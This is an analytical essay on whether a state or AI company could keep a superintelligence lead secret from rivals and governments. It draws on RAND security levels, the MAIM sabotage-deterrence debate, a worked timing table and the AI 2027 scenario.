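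Katzke and Futerman think China would probably realise if the United States were close to superintelligence. They mention energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity as possible signs. However, these mostly indicate a project's size, and a rival would still have to work out which of several large projects was pulling ahead. The rival could also raise a false alarm. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

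Hiding a lead is expensive at first, when a company is barely ahead and needs the money from releasing its best model. Once it is far enough ahead, it can sell a deliberately weakened model that still beats everyone else's.

### Keeping the secret

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* explains the five security levels that RAND researchers have defined for AI developers. The lowest keeps out hobbyists, while the highest has to stop intelligence organisations with more than 1,000 people, who might recruit staff, tamper with hardware and analyse a building's electromagnetic emissions in the same operation. Developers mainly need to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

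In 2024 AI developers were far from the highest level of security. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. A security expert told him that even after a crash security programme by the companies, China could probably steal the model weights if it made this its top priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also found frontier AI research vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. Security has probably improved since then, but Aschenbrenner expected that defences strong enough to stop a state would take years to build.

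Aschenbrenner's best example of private companies that keep secrets is quantitative trading firms. People told him that an hour's conversation could reveal enough to wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet the firms stay ahead. But it is well known that these firms make a lot of money. They hide only how they make it, while an AI leader would also have to hide that it was doing unusually well.

Keeping the lead secret is harder than preventing theft, because a thief has to copy an enormous file or understand a complicated method, while an informant only has to say that the company's internal model is far better than anyone realises. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, says the strictest rules only need to apply to the small groups working directly with the most advanced models. But far more people would learn of the lead by using the model or noticing what it had done. Vetting all of them would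 be slow and might exclude many of the best researchers, since by one count nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can spy on it, they can copy its work and keep up, and if they can't, they may attack. The leader is probably worst off in between, when spies learn that the lead exists but can't steal what produced it. The rival then knows it is losing and has no peaceful way to catch up.

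### Will rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival gained control of superintelligence. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has a reason not to try. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, but the sabotage comes before the dangerous AI exists, not in retaliation for an attack.

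The sabotage could escalate in stages. A rival might begin by spying and getting insiders to tamper with models, then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a determined state could already do this. Large data centres are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat, and a state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Military cyber units also prepare such attacks routinely, so a government could have a plan ready long before it was alarmed enough to use it.

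Critics doubt that the threat would work. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that nobody has defined a clear red line or could monitor one. He thinks automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that vague red lines can still deter. For instance, nobody has specified how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke nuclear retaliation, but states still seem reluctant to test that threshold.

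*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different objection, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and gets attacked, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even then, because the state has to spend heavily on protecting its project, and others can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Delaney have pointed out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart, so neither side may ever have a lead worth attacking.

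Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The other 75 per cent includes outcomes where China knows everything and decides not to attack, or attacks and the Americans carry on regardless, so it isn't the chance that hiding would succeed.

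Most of what the critics describe would help a leader that wanted to hide. Vague red lines and poor monitoring make it easier for a lead to grow unopposed. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they stay doubtful, China could have accurate reports of American progress and still not be alarmed. Such doubt would help the leader more than secrecy would, but the leader couldn't count on it.

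But poor monitoring can also provoke an attack. Arnold points out that a frightened state may prefer to act on weak evidence, because missing a real breakthrough would be much worse for it than a false alarm. He also thinks a state would have good reason to spread false information understating its progress, and that this would make the situation less stable, especially if its rival found out. Debs and Monteiro found the same problem with secret arms programmes, where a search that finds nothing may not reassure anyone.

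### Turning a lead into power

To gain power over others with an AI model, its owner has to use it to build weapons, break into systems, make money or persuade people, and many of these activities are visible. Winter-Levy contrasts two military uses. If a state used AI to sort through intelligence it was already collecting, rivals might never know that it had become much better at tracking their missile launchers. But if it tried to fill the oceans with sensors and build huge missile defences, rivals would see the construction and have time to respond.

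Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology. Winter-Levy says they would need testing, new doctrine and institutional changes even if the technical problems disappeared overnight. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the leader's real advantage is developing and fielding successive breakthroughs faster than anyone else. This is plausible for software, but new aircraft or missile defences still need factories, which the leader would have to build or convert from existing ones.

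A leader that threatens to use a secret capability faces the trade-off Green and Long described between revealing it and concealing it. A new way into military networks, for example, might stop working within days of the first demonstration. The leader could instead use its advantage covertly, such as by sabotaging rival AI projects and making the failures look like accidents. It could probably do this for a while, but a long run of accidents would look suspicious.

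The leader would also have to decide to act. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, says in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it before others catch up. He compares this with the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, which Winter-Levy cites as evidence that political and moral constraints can matter even when a state is far ahead.

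### How long each side needs

Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into an advantage faster than other states can adapt. For a hidden lead, the question is whether the leader can make it decisive and use it before rivals notice, believe what they see and respond effectively.

This example illustrates the comparison with invented numbers. A leader starts six months ahead of its rival, and its lead becomes decisive at five years, measured by the rival's normal rate of progress. The leader then needs six months to turn that lead into power. If it works openly, the rival takes three months to notice, three to be convinced and three to act. If it hides its progress, the rival takes nine months to notice instead of three.

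In the slow case, AI makes the leader's research twice as fast. The leader gains one month on its rival every month, so it needs 54 months to get five years ahead. In the fast case, AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast. The leader gains nine months every month, so it needs only six months.

| Leader's speed compared with the rival's | Lead is large enough after | Leader can use it after | Rival responds to an open project after | Rival responds to a hidden project after |
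|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 54 months | 60 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 10 times, with two years of construction | 6 months | 30 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 55 times | 1 month | 7 months | 9 months | 15 months |

Concealment changes the result only in the second row. In the slow case, the rival has years to spare whether or not the leader hides its strength. At 55 times the normal speed, the rival responds too late even if the leader hides nothing. In the third row, the leader has to build factories, and the rival spots them within a month and responds six months later. Hiding strength therefore matters only if the leader progresses fast enough to beat a late response but not an early one, and can use its lead without building much.

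These examples favor the leader because the rival never speeds up. If the rival instead automates its own research six months after the leader does, the lead in the slow case peaks at 12 months of normal progress and never becomes decisive. In the fast case, the lead reaches exactly five years just as the rival starts to accelerate. With a head start of only three months, it would have stopped at two and a half years. Spies who steal the leader's methods shorten the head start further, so protecting the methods may matter more than hiding the progress.

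Secrecy can also slow the leader down, because the leader may have to give up revenue, outside experts and staff who refuse to work under tight security. If this reduced its research speed from ten times its rival's to five times, it would need thirteen and a half months to get far enough ahead and six more to use the lead. The rival would respond after fifteen months, so the slowdown caused by secrecy would leave the leader too little time to use its lead.

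The evidence so far is closest to the slow case. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at about twice its own earlier pace, with a wide margin of error. That estimate appeared about a year after the faster period began, even with the company's cooperation, so it is plausible that a hidden project would take nine months to notice. Progress may keep getting faster, and a company could move from the first row towards the second.

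A rival also has options other than sabotage. If it fears for its nuclear weapons, it can drive its missile launchers faster, cover roads with netting or put out more decoys. Winter-Levy notes that these measures don't require advanced technology. A country that takes them early may not need to know exactly how far ahead the leader is.

### Who is hiding, and from whom?

A state hiding from other states has powers no company has. It can imprison people who leak, vet staff thoroughly and use its own intelligence agencies to hunt for spies. But a national AI project would become the main target of every rival intelligence agency. Katzke and Futerman also point out that the extreme security such a project would need probably means concentrating the work, which makes the project easier to destroy in a single attack. If its rivals have nuclear weapons, the state would also have to overcome those.

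A company hiding its lead from its own government could endanger that government with a much smaller lead than a rival country would need, because nuclear deterrence hardly protects a government from a company on its own territory. But the government can stop the company without missiles, by arresting its executives, seizing its computers or cutting off its electricity. Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to steal the world's resources without serious consequences.

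The company would also have to keep out foreign spies without much official help, although Aschenbrenner thinks that only the government can provide that level of protection. Foreign governments might learn of the lead first, and the company's own government might find out by spying on them. The company's best hope is that officials don't understand what they are seeing. Officials often depend on the developers for expertise, so convincing them may take much longer than stopping the company afterwards.

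A state and a company working together could hide a lead better than either could alone. The company would keep selling ordinary products while the state provided security and kept regulators away. Competitors, legislators and many officials might still notice something or object. When the NSA reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research, The New York Times had the story within weeks. Such secrecy would also give a few people enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligent system would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, and that a secret project would give the public no chance to object.

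### The AI 2027 scenario

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a fictional story that includes most of this argument. A company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to build the next. By January 2027 it has a model that roughly triples the speed of its research on algorithms, which it does not release. The only people who know the model's full abilities are a small group at the company, a few dozen American officials and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years. China steals the model's weights the next month. In October a whistleblower tells the press about a later model, and the government tightens its control of the company.

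In the story, the lead stays hidden from the public for months but not from the main rival. These events are fictional, so they are not evidence that a real company would be as easy to spy on. But they show how secrecy can fail against one audience and work against another, as it did for the Manhattan Project.

The actual speed of research has been quite close to the scenario's. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster in early 2026. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic measures something different, but both figures describe AI speeding up AI research.

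Events have differed more from the scenario on secrecy. In the scenario, OpenBrain is clearly ahead of other American companies, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close competitors, so they have reasons to publish results and release models. Real developers have also shown outsiders much more than OpenBrain does. It is too early to compare the scenario's theft and leak with real events, because both are set in 2027. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

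### Would openness be safer?

A leader that fears sabotage could try to reassure its rivals instead of hiding from them. In a 2017 analysis, Bostrom thinks openness about goals and safety measures is probably good for everyone, but that sharing source code and science, and possibly revealing capabilities, could make the race tighter. A leader that publishes only how far ahead it is may confirm its rivals' worst fears. Fearon's commitment problem also remains, because a promise not to use a decisive lead means little once nobody can enforce it. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to build a replacement without that limit, but he doubts the country would accept such a strict constraint.

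Katzke and Futerman think both countries would hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. In their simple model, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1 to each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (The table in their paper swaps the last two figures, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine.

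The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a state gains little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A government that thinks it could win safely in secret will place a high value on racing alone. Its rivals can work that out, and they will want to inspect its data centres before they believe it is holding back.

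Security makes inspection harder. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that if states rely on threats of sabotage, their AI projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for other states to see and disrupt. A leader that blocked everyone would be safer from theft, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, rivals could threaten it only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a heavily protected, secretive race to cause panic.

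So secrecy could make sabotage either less or more likely. It helps a leader that nobody suspects, because rivals don't attack a threat they haven't thought of. But if rivals already watch the leader closely, secrecy hides evidence that might have reassured them, and they stay suspicious. The United States, China and the largest AI companies are all watched this closely now.

Researchers at RAND have proposed making a lead less frightening instead of threatening whoever has it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience, so that a country could withstand a period when another was ahead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack on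 suspicion. A resilient state is also harder to overpower by surprise, so its rival would gain less from hiding a lead. But if progress is fast enough, neither side may have time to become resilient.
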